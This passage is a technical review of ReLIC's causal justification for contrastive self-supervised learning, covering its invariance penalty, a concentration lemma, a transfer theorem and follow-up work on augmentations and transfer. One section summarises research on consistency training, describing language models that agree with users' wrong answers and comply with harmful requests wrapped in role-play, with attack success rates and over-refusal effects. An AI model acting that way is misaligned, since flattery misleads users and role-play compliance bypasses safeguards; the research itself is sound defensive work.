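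The causal argument predicts this trade-off, since an encoder that discards style should do worse on the proxy task and better on real ones. But the result fits the other explanation equally well, that the penalty stops the network from pushing the representations of similar animals apart, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. A control does rule out the simpler explanation that any softening of the labels would help. Giving every wrong candidate the same small target probability lowered accuracy to 61.2%.

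Accuracy also depended on the penalty's weight α, and was best at α = 10. It declined from α = 20 upwards, probably because the network could no longer tell photographs apart well enough. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for MoCo, a contrastive method, but by only 0.5 points for an improved version with better augmentations and a larger critic.

### The network's probabilities and the true ones

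In the definition of invariance, the distribution of $Y^R$ given f(X) depends only on the data and the encoder. It gives the share of altered pictures mapped to a certain vector that come from each photograph. The penalty instead compares the probabilities that the network computes. Mitrovic and colleagues use the same symbol for both, so the difference is easy to overlook.

The penalty can be zero even when f(X) is not invariant. This happens in the earlier collection of four photographs, a cow and a camel each on grass and on sand, if f records both the animal and the ground but the critic g discards the ground. For any picture of a cow, the softmax then gives probability 1/2 to each cow photograph, whatever colour the ground is painted. The two lists of probabilities therefore always agree, but f(X) still fails the definition of invariance, as the repainting example showed.

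This matters because later tasks use f(X), not the critic's output, so a classifier trained on f(X) could still rely on grass to recognise cows. The critic in ReLIC's standard version is a four-layer network that reduces 2,048 numbers to 128, so it can discard a lot of information that f retains.

The penalty is also stricter than the theory requires. Suppose one augmented view shows the whole cow and another only a leg. A predictor should be less certain about the leg. The definition of invariance allows this, because the rule from representation to label can stay the same while f(X) takes different values. But the penalty discourages the difference because it compares predictions for views of the same photograph. This makes it closer to the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues than to the invariance in the causal argument.

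A well-trained softmax plausibly approximates the true distribution given g(f(X)), on the candidates and augmentations used in training. But that wouldn't make the distribution given f(X) invariant, and the result that carries invariance over to real tasks is about f(X).

### Pulling similar photographs together

Mitrovic and colleagues give a second justification for the penalty that, unlike the first, concerns f(X) directly. If two photographs of stingrays have nearly identical augmented versions, an encoder that maps each photograph close to its own augmented versions must map the two photographs close together. The penalty should therefore gather similar photographs into tight groups, which makes them easier to classify.

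Their concentration lemma makes this precise for a modified loss. It replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a limit on distances between representations:

$$\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i^{a}) \rVert^2 \le \rho \quad \text{for every augmentation } a.$$

The lemma assumes that the pictures are bounded, that the limit is active at the solution, and that f is Lipschitz, which means that a constant L bounds how fast its output can change as the picture changes. The proof puts a ball around each photograph, large enough to contain all its augmented versions, which lie within a squared distance B. If the balls of two photographs overlap, some picture in the overlap is close to both. Each photograph's representation is within √ρ of that picture's, so the two are at most 2√ρ apart. (The published proof adds squared distances as if they were distances and gets a slightly smaller bound, but this affects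 only the constants.)

The next step is to count overlaps. Let q be the share of photographs whose balls overlap with that of any given photograph. The variance of the representations, $\sigma_f^2$, and the variance of the pictures, $\sigma_x^2$, then satisfy

$$\sigma_f^2 \le \Big(q\,\frac{2\rho L}{B} + (1-q)\,L\Big)\,\sigma_x^2 .$$

Lowering ρ shrinks the first term but not the second. For L > 1, the bound guarantees a contraction only if q exceeds 1 − 1/L, so with L = 10, more than 90% of pairs would have to overlap. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that the augmentations determine q, and that there may be no ρ that works if q is too small or f is not smooth enough.

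The proof therefore refines the argument with chains of overlapping photographs. Two photographs that don't overlap may both overlap with a third. If each pair overlaps independently with the same probability, results on random graphs imply that chains connect all N photographs once that probability exceeds roughly log N / N, which is 0.7% for a thousand photographs. The proof assumes the chains are three or four steps long and concludes that $\sigma_f^2 \le \sigma_x^2/\kappa$ whenever ρ ≤ B/(6Lκ), for any κ ≥ 1.

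Independent overlaps are a strong assumption, because photographs come in clusters. Pictures of brown cows on pasture may all overlap with one another but with no picture of a white cow in snow, so that no chain connects the two groups. The proof also treats every point in a ball as an augmented version, but cropping and recolouring produce only a few of the pictures within a given distance. Two balls can therefore overlap even when the photographs share no augmented version.

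The lemma also does not use labels. Two photographs are neighbours if their pixels are similar, and a cow and a camel on the same grass may be closer than two cows on different ground. If chains of neighbours connect the whole collection, everything contracts, and a linear classifier gains nothing when all distances shrink by the same factor. For the classifier to benefit, photographs of one class have to move closer together relative to other classes. Mitrovic and colleagues measured this after training with the real loss by dividing the distance between class averages by the spread within a class. The ratio was typically higher for ReLIC than for SimCLR. It can rise because classes become tighter or because they move apart, so the measurement shows better separation but not necessarily the concentration in the lemma.

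### Whether augmented pictures really overlap

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) base a theory of contrastive learning on the overlap between augmented views of different images in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. They point out that strong cropping turns photographs of different cars into similar close-ups of tyres. Training a model to match each tyre to its own car then draws the cars' representations together. Augmentations that are too weak leave photographs of one class unconnected, while overly strong ones connect different classes.

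They also construct a case in which all views of a photograph have the same representation and the representations are spread evenly, which lowers the contrastive loss, but a classifier does no better than guessing. Adding ReLIC's penalty would not exclude this case, because its two lists of probabilities are equal when all views have the same representation, which makes the penalty zero.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, doubt that augmented images overlap enough in practice to explain the success of contrastive learning. In their example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the first few entries determine the label. An augmentation multiplies all the other entries by a random number between 0 and 1, which shrinks them but keeps their signs. Augmented versions of different inputs never coincide, because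 the original input can be recovered from the signs.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Both constructed representations are completely invariant to the augmentation and reach the lowest possible contrastive loss, so ReLIC's full loss is also the same for both, whatever the value of α. The linear encoder has the worst loss of the five but nearly perfect accuracy. The difference comes from the kind of function the encoder can compute. Saunshi and colleagues prove more generally that when augmented versions don't overlap, any guarantee that ignores the kind of function the encoder can compute is vacuous.

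That objection only partly applies to the concentration lemma, because the lemma assumes a smooth encoder. The useless representation depends on reading signs from numbers shrunk almost to zero, where a tiny change in the input flips the sign, and an encoder with a modest L can't do that reliably. But the penalty doesn't make the encoder smooth. If smoothness rules out the useless representation in practice, that is partly due to the network's architecture and training, which the causal graph doesn't describe.

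### SimCLR and BYOL as special cases

Mitrovic and colleagues present several earlier methods as different choices within their formula. Setting α = 0 and h = f gives SimCLR's contrastive loss, apart from details such as which photographs serve as candidates. BYOL requires larger changes, because it drops the contrastive term, leaving only the penalty, and measures disagreement by the squared distance between two vectors instead of a divergence between probabilities.

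| Method | Contrastive term | Penalty | Target encoder | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | none | f itself | whole batch |
| BYOL | no | squared distance | running average of f | none |
| CO2 with MoCo | yes | divergence over wrong candidates | running average of f | 65,536 stored vectors |
| ReLIC | yes | divergence over all candidates | either | small random sample |

The explicit penalty was not new in 2020, since BYOL trained on little else. The causal argument explains why one would want the views to agree, but not why BYOL avoids collapse without a contrastive term.

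SimCLR has no explicit invariance penalty, but its loss still favours invariance because the encoder has to recognise each photograph from an altered copy. Mitrovic and colleagues call this an implicit invariance constraint. The practical question about ReLIC is therefore how much an explicit penalty adds to such a loss.

### More views and missing backgrounds

Tomasev and colleagues extended the method to ReLICv2, mainly by changing the augmentations. They use four large views and two small views of each image. The small views cover at most 14% of the image's area, so they often show only part of the object. The encoder f processes all six views, while the target encoder processes only the four large ones. The loss compares each of the six with each of the four, and each of these 24 comparisons has its own contrastive term and penalty.

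The other addition is a program that finds the main object in a photograph and replaces everything else with a uniform grey of random brightness. The program is trained without labels, by refining the rough outlines that older, hand-designed methods produce for 2,500 images. Most augmentations only shift style, as the example with hues showed, but this one sets the background to a value unrelated to the original. In that respect it is the closest of ReLIC's augmentations to the operation do(S = s).

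In experiments with 300 passes through the data, accuracy was 75.2% with no backgrounds removed, 75.4% with a tenth removed, and 73.7% with all removed. Removing all of them should have worked best if backgrounds were pure style. One reason it did not may be that imperfect outlines can cut away parts of the object. Another may be that the encoder then never sees ordinary backgrounds in its large views, although it has to handle them in the test. Adding two small views raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but adding more reduced it, presumably because different crops hide different features and the encoder keeps only what all of them share.

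To find out how much the penalty contributes, Tomasev and colleagues gave SimCLR the same views and masks and trained all the methods for 100 passes:

| Method | Two ordinary views | Six views and background removal |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ReLIC | 61.1% | 67.5% |

The ReLICv2 paper concludes that invariance plays a crucial role, because ReLIC gained 6.4 points from the new views and SimCLR only 1.7. But ReLIC gained more partly because it started lower. With two views and this little training, it did worse than SimCLR, though it does better after 1,000 passes. When both methods use the new views, ReLICv2 leads by 1.3 points. Even that lead may not come from the penalty alone, because ReLICv2 also uses a target encoder and fewer wrong candidates.

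The number of wrong candidates hardly affects ReLICv2's accuracy, which was 75.1% with one, 75.4% with ten and 75.2% with 4,096. The target encoder's update rule matters more. Accuracy was 73.5% when the target encoder copied f at every step and 75.5% when it was a slow running average of f.

### Adversarial views

An adversarial example is an input with tiny alterations, of a kind no camera would produce, chosen to make a network fail. Adversarial contrastive learning trains on such inputs. It searches for the small change to each view that most increases the contrastive loss, and trains the encoder to match the views despite these changes.

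Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, add this step to ReLIC's causal graph. The picture x now leads to an adversarial version $\tilde x$, which leads to the proxy label. They then require the product of the two steps to be the same under any two augmentations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$:

$$p^{do(\tau_i)}(y^R \mid \tilde x)\, p^{do(\tau_i)}(\tilde x \mid x) = p^{do(\tau_j)}(y^R \mid \tilde x)\, p^{do(\tau_j)}(\tilde x \mid x).$$

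Their penalty measures the divergence between the two sides. They add it to the adversarial contrastive loss, along with a second penalty of the same form in which the adversarial change has size zero. Each penalty has a weight of 0.5.

Xu and colleagues' formula for the version without adversarial changes differs from ReLIC's penalty, although they describe the two as the same. ReLIC compares one photograph with many candidates, and the probabilities of the candidates add up to one. The denominator in Xu and colleagues' formula instead adds up every photograph's similarity to *its own* altered version, so the probabilities add up to one over the photographs in the batch. As a result, the penalty is zero if both augmentations move all photographs equally far. Xu and colleagues also say that the penalty implicitly makes each of the two steps invariant, but equal products don't guarantee this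 because their factors can differ, as in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.6.

The penalties still improved accuracy consistently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they raised accuracy under linear evaluation from 78.3% to 80.0% on ordinary pictures and from 37.4% to 38.9% on adversarial ones. When the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier sorted pictures into a hundred other classes, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 32.6% to 39.5%. These results support penalising disagreement in adversarial training, but they are weaker evidence for the causal derivation, because the formula used in the experiments doesn't follow closely from it.

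### A similar penalty for language models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts. A language model may answer a question correctly but agree with a wrong answer if the user suggests one. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the request is wrapped in a role-play. The question or request corresponds to content, and the text added around it corresponds to style. But Irpan and colleagues don't use a causal graph. They trace their method to data augmentation and to the consistency methods that inspired CO2.

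One version trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with its own answer to the plain one. The other penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the two prompts. Unlike ReLIC, which treats two augmented views alike, both versions use the plain prompt as the standard. They therefore require the model to behave well on plain prompts; otherwise, they could make it consistently unsafe.

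For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on activations prevented fewer attacks but also caused fewer of these refusals.

Training on answers can make a network's outputs more consistent while its internal representations move further apart. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, this training made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but the distance between its activations on plain and wrapped prompts grew.

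## When invariance carries over from one prediction target to another

ReLIC trains a network to identify which photograph in a collection it has been shown. This task isn't useful in itself, and ReLIC uses it only because the real tasks are still unknown. The causal argument therefore depends on invariance carrying over from these invented labels to real ones. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty lies in one of the conditions.

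### Fine and coarse targets

Any target splits a dataset into classes. In a collection of pet photographs, the question "cat or dog?" produces two classes, and the question "which breed?" produces many. Every poodle is a dog and every Siamese is a cat, so each breed lies inside a single one of the two larger classes. Breed is therefore a *refinement* of species. In general, one target refines another if each of its classes is a subset of some class of the other. Each coarse class is then a union of fine ones, and a fixed table g translates fine labels into coarse ones:

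$$Y_t = g(Y^R).$$

A target can refine one target but not another. Breed, for example, does not refine "indoors or outdoors", because people photograph poodles in both places.

A single target can also refine several others. Mitrovic and colleagues use the example of sorting pictures by whether they show something aquatic and by whether they show an animal. A target with one class for each of the four combinations refines both questions, and no coarser target does. A fish, a ship, a dog and a chair would each fall into a different class. The number of classes can grow quickly with the number of questions, and ten unrelated yes-or-no questions may need as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

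### The theorem and its proof

The theorem says that if $Y^R$ refines every target in a family, and f(X) is an invariant representation for $Y^R$ under style interventions, then f(X) is also invariant for every target in the family. For any two styles s and s′, the proof runs as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) &= \sum_y P^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid Y^R=y,\, f(X))\; P^{do(s)}(Y^R=y \mid f(X)) \\
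&= \sum_y P^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid Y^R=y)\; P^{do(s)}(Y^R=y \mid f(X)) \\
&= \sum_y P(Y_t \mid Y^R=y)\; P^{do(s)}(Y^R=y \mid f(X)) \\
&= \sum_y P(Y_t \mid Y^R=y)\; P^{do(s')}(Y^R=y \mid f(X)) \\
&= P^{do(s')}(Y_t \mid f(X)).
\end{aligned}
$$

The reasons for the five equalities, from top to bottom, are:

1. The law of total probability, which needs no assumption, splits the prediction of $Y_t$ by the value of $Y^R$.
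2. The proxy label fixes the real one. Once we know that a picture shows a poodle, its representation can't tell us anything more about whether it shows a dog, so f(X) drops out of the left factor.
3. Style does not affect the link between the two labels. A new background doesn't turn poodles into cats.
4. The prediction of the proxy label is invariant, which is the theorem's hypothesis.
5. The same steps in reverse, for s′, lead back to the prediction of $Y_t$.

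The published proof merges the first two lines and gives no reason for dropping f(X), the step that requires the refinement. A slightly weaker condition would be enough for this step, that f(X) adds nothing about the real label once the proxy label is known. For example, the theorem would still hold if annotators mislabelled 5% of the poodles at random.

With exact labels, the proof amounts to adding up probabilities. Suppose that, given a certain value of f(X), the image shows a poodle with probability 0.5, a beagle with probability 0.2 and a Siamese with probability 0.3. The probability of a dog is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If changing the background doesn't alter any of the three probabilities, it can't alter the probability of a dog either.

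### What instance labels leave to check

The future targets are unknown during training, so nobody can check directly that a proxy refines them. Instance discrimination avoids this problem because each of its classes contains a single photograph, which cannot belong to two classes of another target. On a fixed dataset, instance labels therefore refine every target, even an arbitrary one such as whether the file name has an even number of letters.

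The third equality distinguishes the tasks for which the argument works from those for which it fails, which a condition that every target meets can't do. With instance labels, it requires each photograph's real label to stay the same across all its augmentations. If photograph 17 shows a brown cow and the task is to name the coat colour, recolouring violates this requirement, because some altered versions show a black cow. Keeping the label "brown" because the original cow was brown would make the theorem apply, but to a label that no longer describes the picture, and the resulting invariance would be harmful in a herd with real black cows.

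*Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) starts from this condition. It declares some inputs equivalent and considers the family of tasks that respect the equivalence. A *maximal invariant* is a function M that takes the same value for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent:

$$x \sim x' \iff M(x) = M(x').$$

Instance labels resemble a maximal invariant for the relation "altered versions of the same photograph", but overlap between augmented pictures complicates this. If a strong crop of a car and a strong crop of a lorry produce the same close-up of a tyre, that close-up is equivalent to both photographs, so the photographs are equivalent to each other. A maximal invariant then gives the car and the lorry the same value, and telling them apart is no longer one of the tasks that respect the equivalence. Overlap between photographs of one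 class may help learning, as the previous section described, but overlap between classes means that the theorem no longer covers some real tasks.

The theorem is also restricted to a fixed dataset and does not cover new photographs, because they have no instance labels. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network that ignores the background in its training pictures also ignores it in new ones.

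### Two counterexamples

Suppose f(X) is the breed of the animal and nothing else, which makes it invariant for breed. The later task is to say whether the animal is shown indoors. In the training pictures, 80% of the poodles and 20% of the huskies are indoors, so breed is a useful clue. Then someone pastes a living room behind every animal. The probability of "indoors" rises from 0.8 to 1 given a poodle and from 0.2 to 1 given a husky, so f(X) is not invariant for the later task even though it is invariant for breed.

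Breed does not refine the target here, so the second equality may not hold. Using instance labels as the proxy would fix that step, since every original photograph is either indoors or outdoors. The conclusion still would not follow, because the new background changes the answer for individual photographs, which makes the third equality fail. No choice of proxy can make a representation of the animal predict the background stably when the background changes.

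The other counterexample shows that invariance for a coarse target does not imply invariance for a finer one. Suppose that for one value of f(X) the probabilities of poodle, beagle and Siamese are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) under one kind of lighting and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) under another. The prediction of breed changes with the lighting, but the prediction of species does not, because the probabilities of dog and cat are (0.6, 0.4) in both cases.

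A fine proxy therefore requires more of a representation than any single coarse task does, and instance discrimination requires the most. Mitrovic and colleagues expect that coarser refinements would need less data, both for learning the representation and for fine-tuning it. They suggest using metadata to group pictures into coarser classes, but leave the experiments to future work. A coarser proxy also brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to be confident that it refines the later tasks.

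### When the invariance is only approximate

A trained network won't satisfy the invariance exactly, so it is worth knowing how errors carry over. Let P and Q be the distributions of the proxy label given f(X) under two styles. ReLIC measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and merging classes can never increase this quantity. For two classes with probabilities $p_1, p_2$ under P and $q_1, q_2$ under Q,

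$$(p_1+p_2)\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{q_1+q_2} \;\le\; p_1\log\frac{p_1}{q_1} + p_2\log\frac{p_2}{q_2}.$$

The gap between the two sides is $p_1+p_2$ times the divergence between the ways P and Q divide the merged class, and a divergence is never negative. In the example with the two dog breeds, the divergence is 0.64 before merging and zero afterwards.

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a statement about probabilities. For any event A,

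$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P, Q)}.$$

If the divergence for the proxy label is 0.02, the probability of any coarse class changes by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of classes, and it can be nearly exact. In the earlier example of the ReLIC loss, the lists (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a divergence of 0.085, so the bound is 0.21, and the largest actual change is 0.2.

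A change of 0.1 can still flip an answer, for example when the probability of a dog drops from 0.55 to 0.45. The change can also be larger on some photographs. An average divergence of 0.02 could mean perfect agreement on nine photographs in ten and a divergence of 0.2 on the tenth, where the bound on the change is 0.32.

The link between the labels can also be imperfect. Suppose that a change of style alters the probability of the real label by up to δ, for a given photograph and representation. The bound then becomes

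$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P, Q)}.$$

Training can make the second term small but cannot change δ, which depends on the task and the augmentations. If recolouring changes the right answer for a photograph with probability 0.3, the bound is 0.4 even with a divergence of 0.02. The bounds also apply to the true probabilities given f(X), whereas the penalty compares the network's own probabilities.

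### Stable is not the same as accurate

Mitrovic and colleagues conclude from the theorem that f(X) "generalizes" to the later tasks. The equations show only that the rule for predicting the label from the representation is stable, which is also true of a constant representation.

Accuracy on the proxy task provides part of what is missing. If a classifier on top of f(X) picks the right photograph 95% of the time under every augmentation, we can use a table to look up the real label of the photograph it picks and be right at least 95% of the time. But the table needs a real label for every photograph in the collection, which self-supervised learning is meant to avoid, and it has no entry for a new photograph. If the proxy task were to identify one of a hundred breeds instead, the table would need only a hundred entries, which fits the expectation that coarser refinements need fewer labels.

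In practice, people train a linear classifier on a modest number of labels and use it on new pictures. This works only if a simple rule can separate the representations of one class from the rest. The transfer theorem does not address this condition, but the concentration lemma in the previous section is an attempt to explain why it might hold.

### What a family of tasks requires

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, approach transfer from the opposite side. They ask which differences between inputs a representation has to keep if it is to serve a given family of later tasks. Let two inputs be equivalent if every task in the family gives them the same answer:

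$$x \sim x' \iff h(x) = h(x') \text{ for every task } h \text{ in the family}.$$

The classes of this relation form the coarsest description of an input that is enough for all the tasks. For the questions about aquatic things and animals, these are the four classes above.

Their refinement lemma shows that enlarging the family can never make the required description coarser, because two inputs that agree on all tasks of the larger family also agree on the tasks of any smaller family it contains. The accompanying impossibility result shows that if a representation merges two inputs that some task separates, no predictor using that representation can get both right on that task. The resulting error rate depends on how often this happens. If an encoder gives the red and yellow versions of a car the same vector, and 60% of these cars are red, any predictor of colour from that vector is wrong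 for at least 40% of them.

Comparing the lemma with the ReLIC argument shows a tension between covering more tasks and allowing more augmentations. When the proxy consists of instance labels, adding a task to the family never violates the refinement condition. But each new task may depend on something that the augmentations change, so the set of harmless augmentations can shrink but never grow. A family containing every possible task would require the encoder to tell all inputs apart, so no augmentation that changes the picture would be harmless.

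#### Equal on the training task, unequal afterwards

Meng and colleagues trained encoders on a labelled source task, froze them, and fitted new predictors for other tasks. They trained some of the encoders with an extra loss term for predicting a chosen description of the input. The experiments are therefore about retaining information rather than self-supervised learning, but they address the same question of what survives a change of task.

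On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes, every encoder reached 100% accuracy on the source task. In 1,004 evaluations on new rules with 1 to 16 labelled examples per state, encoders trained on the source task alone scored an average of 0.641, and those trained with the extra term scored 0.604. On CIFAR-100, the extra term instead raised the score on new tasks with few labels by 0.172, although the nine pairs of encoders differed by an average of only 0.0036 on the source task.

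The effect of the extra term depends on whether later tasks use the description it preserves. To test this, Meng and colleagues used inputs in one of three states (match, mismatch or unknown). The later tasks combined the states of two inputs, such as whether at least one of them is a match. With few labels, preserving the state raised the average score by 0.172 again, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.099 to 0.259. With full supervision, the gain was 0.024, and its interval included zero. A well-chosen term therefore helped mainly when labels were scarce, although a poorly chosen one slightly hurt performance.

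#### Information that a predictor cannot use

A representation can keep the required information and still predict poorly. Meng and colleagues applied reversible changes of coordinates to one frozen representation. Applying the same change to every input left the score at 0.410. When each input received one of two, four or eight changes, the score fell to 0.345, 0.268 and 0.184 respectively. When the change varied from input to input, the score fell to 0.015. Undoing the changes restored 0.410 each time, so no information had been lost. The scores fell because the predictor had no single rule that worked for all inputs.

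Under linear evaluation, the finest proxy is not necessarily the best, even when it refines every task and the encoder learns it perfectly. In an example from the paper's appendix, the input is two independent random bits and the task is to say whether they differ. One representation records only the answer, while a finer one records both bits. A linear classifier makes no errors with the coarser representation, but it gets at least a quarter of the cases wrong with the finer one, because no straight line separates the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) of a square from the other two.

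### Matched and mismatched invariances

In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) built a family of synthetic datasets to measure how much these distinctions matter for real networks. They pasted photographs of 61 objects onto nature scenes and altered the objects in up to 18 ways, such as rotating them, blurring them or inverting their colours. They trained a network to classify 30 objects under three kinds of alteration. They then froze it and trained a new output layer to classify other objects, under either the same three kinds of alteration or three different ones.

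The networks did about equally well on their training tasks, but those trained with matching alterations transferred much better in every comparison. On the synthetic data, matching mattered more than the network's architecture or increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its effect was comparable to that of architecture, and similar to or smaller than that of more data. Speicher and colleagues point out that this last comparison is hard to interpret, because additional photographs of cars also show more angles and colours, so training on them also makes the network somewhat more invariant.

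They also trained networks on nested sets of one to eight alterations. Networks trained on more alterations than the later task required lost no accuracy, staying close to 100%, while those trained on fewer did clearly worse. Extra invariance is thus harmless as long as the later task doesn't depend on the information it removes.

Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 pictures. A network could then learn either the class of the picture or the identity of the object. There were ten classes and ten objects, so guessing gives 10% accuracy on either.

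| Training pictures | Training labels | Later accuracy on picture class | Later accuracy on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without objects | Picture class | 89% | 56% |
| Pictures with objects | Picture class | 97% | 15% |
| Objects on black | Object | 28% | 25% |
| Pictures with objects | Object | 13% | 100% |

Both later tests used pictures with objects. In the first two rows, training on pictures with irrelevant objects made the network less sensitive to them, which raised accuracy on the picture class by eight points. It also removed most of the information about the objects, which lowered the score on the other task by 41 points. The network became insensitive to the objects because they varied and did not help predict the training labels, even though nothing in the training identified them as style.

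Speicher and colleagues also measured how far learned invariance extends to new kinds of picture, which the theorem leaves open. They divided the distance between the representations of two altered versions of one picture by the average distance between any two pictures, so zero means full invariance. For networks trained on a given alteration, the invariance carried over almost completely to new objects of the same kind, with a ratio of 0.15 compared with 0.14 on familiar objects. It carried over only weakly to the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 0.37, compared with 0.44 for networks trained without alterations.

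These networks all learned from labels. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, made a similar comparison for MoCo, the contrastive method from the previous section. They trained three networks on ImageNet, one with the usual augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blurring.

The artificial edits taught the networks to ignore some real changes. For photographs of one object from different viewpoints, the representations had an average similarity of 0.88 in the crop-and-flip network and 0.64 in the colour network. For photographs of one material under lamps of different colours, the average was 0.78 in the crop-and-flip network and 0.99 in the colour network. When a spotlight moved around an object, the crop-and-flip network was more stable than the colour network, perhaps because a moving light hides parts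 of an object much as cropping does. The name of an augmentation therefore does not reliably indicate which real changes it teaches a network to ignore.

The best augmentations for one task were sometimes the worst for another. The scores below are accuracies for objects and flowers, and the share of variation explained for facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.

| Task | Usual augmentations | Crops and flips only | Colour and blur only | All three networks combined |
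|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Average over six tasks | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Flower species often differ in colour, so a network that ignores colour classifies them poorly. Locating an eye in a picture requires information about position, which training on crops discourages a network from keeping. In both tasks, some of the usual augmentations can change the correct answer, so the theorem does not fully cover these tasks. The usual set is still a good compromise for recognising objects, probably because researchers chose it for that purpose.

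Ericsson and colleagues recommend combining the three networks, which gave the best average. Part of the gain comes from size alone, since three networks with the usual augmentations averaged 0.69 when combined. For facial landmarks, though, that larger baseline reached only 0.52, so most of the improvement there must come from the different invariances.

### Keeping what the augmentations change

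Training several networks takes a lot of computation. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning), which achieves something similar with one encoder. Several small networks, or heads, process the encoder's output. One head learns to match altered versions of a photograph in the usual way, and each of the others handles one augmentation, such as rotation. For the rotation head, a positive pair is two versions of a photograph with the same rotation but different colours, and versions of that photograph with another rotation are negatives. The encoder therefore has to keep information about the angle as well as the object for all the heads to do their tasks.

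The rotation head uses a finer proxy label, the photograph *together with its angle*. For a task that depends on the angle, the correct answer may change across rotated versions of a photograph, but not within one of these finer classes. The finer label is therefore a refinement of such tasks, as the theorem requires.

The effect is easy to see when the task is to recognise which of four angles a picture has been rotated by. MoCo reached 61.1% accuracy without rotation among its augmentations and 43.3% with it, whereas LooC trained with rotation reached 65.2%. On photographs of 1,010 species, MoCo without rotation reached 36.2%, and LooC with heads for colour and rotation reached 44.0%, or 46.1% using the outputs of the heads instead of the encoder. Not all of this gain comes from the finer labels. When both methods had several heads and the same augmentations, including random changes of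 texture, MoCo reached 43.4% and LooC 45.9%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, use a simpler remedy. A small network φ looks at the representations of two views and predicts how their augmentations differed, for example how much brighter one view is than the other. With ω₁ and ω₂ as the settings of the two augmentations, the loss for crops and colours is

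$$L = L_{\text{agreement}} + \lambda\, \big\lVert \phi\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) - (\omega_1 - \omega_2) \big\rVert^2 .$$

A fully invariant f(X) could not reveal the difference, but the two terms are compatible because the agreement term applies to the output of an additional network, which can discard the colour while f(X) keeps it. The previous section treated this gap between f(X) and the network's output as a weakness in the link between ReLIC's penalty and the invariance of f(X), but the remedy here depends on it.

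For SimSiam trained on STL10, a set of small photographs, the additional term raised accuracy on flower species from 59.2% to 72.2% and on types of food from 34.0% to 41.6%. Most of the gain on flowers came from predicting colour changes, which alone gave 71.1%, while predicting crops alone gave 62.1%. Across two self-supervised methods, each tested on 11 tasks, the term improved all 22 results after training on STL10 and 20 of 22 after training on 100 ImageNet classes. It also improved 9 of 11 results for networks trained on labels, presumably because they too learn to give all altered versions of a picture the same answer. Unlike LooC, the method needs no extra views of each photograph and also works without negative examples.

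Later methods vary the same idea. According to *InfoNCE* (2024), which compares contrastive theory with practice, Zhang and Ma applied different sets of augmentations at different depths of the encoder and gave the network the settings used. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024), a method for music, applies each augmentation at random instead of using LooC's fixed scheme of views. It records which augmentations each example received, and the part of the network responsible for one augmentation matches only examples that did not receive it.

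With these remedies, f(X) no longer satisfies the theorem's premise. A representation that records the colour of a view is generally not an invariant representation of the instance label, and a later classifier can use the colour as a shortcut. Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence of how much harm this does. They trained one network with heads for colour, rotation and texture, and fitted classifiers to the invariant head with or without the others. For the last column, they trained the classifiers on clean pictures of a hundred ImageNet classes and tested them on corrupted ones.

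| Heads used | Clean pictures | Species | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant head only | 78.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| With the colour head | 79.7% | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| With the rotation head | 81.5% | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| With the texture head | 80.3% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| With all three | 82.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Every head improved accuracy on clean pictures and on species. Adding the texture head lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost four points, as the causal argument predicts, because texture is a strong cue in clean pictures but an unreliable one in noisy pictures. Adding the rotation head raised accuracy on corrupted pictures. Most objects in these photographs are upright, whether or not the picture is corrupted, so orientation remained a reliable cue and ignoring it had only discarded useful information.

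## Which causes of the data the representation recovers

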